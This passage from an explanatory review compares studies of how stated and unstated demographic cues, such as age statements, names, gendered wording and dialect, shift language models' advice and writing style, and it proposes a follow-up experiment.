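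The findings on maintainability, or how easily programmers could modify the code later, are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, the effects are negligible, but some of the detailed results are large by the study's own scale. Gupta and colleagues note that comments in another language could affect this score by adding lines, even if the code worked the same way.

Weeber and colleagues provide a better comparison of stated and unstated information because they used the same questions and models for both. They tested three demographic attributes on each of eight tasks, including medical and legal advice, salary recommendations, moral judgements and writing about political issues, which gave 24 combinations. The table shows how many of these combinations had significant differences between groups for three of the six cues.

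| How the model learned about the user | Combinations with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation written by a real person from the group | 9 of 24 |
| Name in the system prompt, which precedes the user's message | 1 of 24 |

The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users and told them to seek medical attention over ten percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated the user's age. These differences might be reasonable if the models associated older age with more work experience or greater medical risk.

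The counts do not measure how large the differences were, and an experiment with more than ten million answers can detect very small ones. Most outcomes were yes-or-no answers or numbers, and for the one task that required longer writing, Weeber and colleagues measured the text's political stance rather than its style. The experiment therefore shows that stating a user's age or gender can change the advice, but not that it changes how the advice is written.

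### Do unstated cues matter more than stated ones?

Telling a model to write as a baby boomer can leave its style almost unchanged, while adding a few hedges to a request can make a job application less formal. Van Koevering and Field describe wording as far more influential than explicit gender cues. The studies behind these seemingly paradoxical results differ in whose identity the cue describes and in what the researchers measured.

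| Study | Cue | Whose identity the cue suggests | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | "Baby boomer" role, Llama 3 | The writer's | Style profile | Almost no change from the default |
| Islam | Stated gender | The reader's | Certainty of short messages | 0.28 to 0.35 standard deviations |
| Van Koevering and Field | Women-associated wording | The user's | Formality of GPT-4's job applications | About 0.3 standard deviations |
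| Van Koevering and Field | Name in the sign-off | The letter writer's | Complexity of the document | No significant effect |
| Weeber and colleagues | Stated age, gender or race | The user's | Mostly short answers | Differences in 20 of 24 combinations |

The results from Islam and Van Koevering and Field are the easiest to compare because both concern style and can be expressed in standard deviations. A reader's stated gender changed certainty about as much as the user's wording changed formality. These are different features in different tasks, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no reason to think unstated cues are generally stronger.

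Van Koevering and Field based their claim on a comparison between wording and names. They added an instruction such as "Sign off as" followed by a common man's or woman's name, and found no significant effect on the document. This is a weak explicit cue because it changed only one name, while the women-associated wording changed much of the request. They also never gave the model a plain statement such as "I am a woman". Weeber and colleagues also found that names in the system prompt had little effect, but that plain statements had more effect than any of the unstated cues.

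Dialect may be an exception. Weeber and colleagues describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in which dialect and explicit statements both had stronger effects than names or earlier conversations. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also compares dialect with stated user profiles, but all the profiles are male, so its results can't be used to compare men and women. Its researchers inserted the dialect markers artificially. They interpret the results from one model, Qwen, as a sign that dialect's effects on safety behaviour depend on how a model was trained. Dialect can also mark a text much more strongly than the small differences between men's and women's writing do.

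A user's wording could plausibly affect style more directly than a persona does. A user who writes "maybe we could" gives the model a sample of hedged, informal language to follow, whereas a persona leaves the model to work out the style. This would explain the hedges in GPT-4's emails without any inference about gender, but not why politeness failed to carry over or how a user's hobbies can influence a model when the writing style stays nearly the same.

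Researchers could test the paradox by giving one model the same writing task with four cues, added separately and in combination: "You are a woman", "I am a woman", a woman's name, and wording associated with women. They would measure the same stylistic features in every text and compare the results with those from equivalent prompts for men. The wording should come from real requests by men and women, since a prompt overloaded with hedges and tag questions would make the unstated cue unrealistically strong.
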